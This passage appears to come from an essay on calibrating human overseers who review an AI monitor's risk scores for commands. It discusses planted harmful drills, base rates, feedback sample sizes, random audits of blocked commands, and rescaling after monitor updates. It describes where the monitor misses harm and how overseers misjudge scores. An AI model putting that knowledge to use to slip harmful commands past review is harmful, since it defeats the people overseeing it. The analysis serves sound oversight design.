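Planted commands are most useful for teaching what harm looks like, especially harm that the monitor misses. The developer in the table would wait 625 days to see 25 real harmful commands with low scores, but the company could plant that many in a month. Each planted command should keep the score the monitor gives it. If designers choose the scores themselves, overseers will learn a relationship between scores and harm that doesn't hold for the real monitor.

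Planted cases are a poor way to teach overseers what a high score means, because they change the base rate of harmful commands. An overseer who practised on the earlier test set, where half the commands were harmful, would learn to block nearly every high score, although only 7.4% of high scores are correct in real work. Even with one planted command a day, five out of every six harmful commands the developer sees would be drills.

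Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up suggests a similar danger for overseers' confidence in themselves. Trained participants did well on a test about as hard as their practice, but would probably have done worse on a much easier or harder one. Practice on obvious attacks could leave overseers too confident about subtle ones. Most of the improvement in the original training came after the first feedback, so a few varied sessions may help overseers more than many similar ones.

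### Learning from the company's record

The 25,000 commands can come from many developers. If 125 developers each review 200 commands a day, the company reaches that total in one day. Software can combine the outcomes and show a developer, for example, that 3 of 40 past commands with the same score were harmful. The developer then doesn't need months of feedback to learn what the score means.

Someone still has to find out what the outcomes were. For blocked commands, the company could have a specialist investigate a random sample and record whether each command would have done harm. The sample has to be random because developers are more likely to complain about blocks that were obviously wrong, so a record built from complaints would make the monitor look worse than it is.

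Benson and Önkal's results only indirectly support showing overseers summaries of the monitor's past scores, because participants saw records of their own forecasts rather than an AI's. Overseers may also ignore such a summary, or give it too little weight beside a prominent score such as "87".

A summary of an overseer's own record needs to cover many decisions, because small samples can give people misleading feedback about their calibration, as Perceptronics notes. Suppose a developer was 90% sure of each of 20 judgements and got 16 right. That suggests overconfidence, but the 95% interval for the developer's true accuracy runs from 58% to 92%, so the developer may have been well calibrated. Asking for a few levels of certainty instead of percentages puts more decisions in each group. Percentages also made the officials in Friedman's study more overconfident.

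Updates to the monitor can make experience harmful. If a company changes its monitor every three months, a developer who needs six months to learn its scores will never catch up. Starting a new record after each update doesn't erase what developers have already learned. Suppose they have learned that a score of 87 means a 30% chance of harm, and the company then corrects the displayed score to 30. A developer who keeps adjusting scores as before will read the 30 as about 3%, and with a 10% cutoff will approve commands they used to block. The company would have to tell developers that a score of 30 now means a 30% chance of harm, and give them some practice with the new scale.
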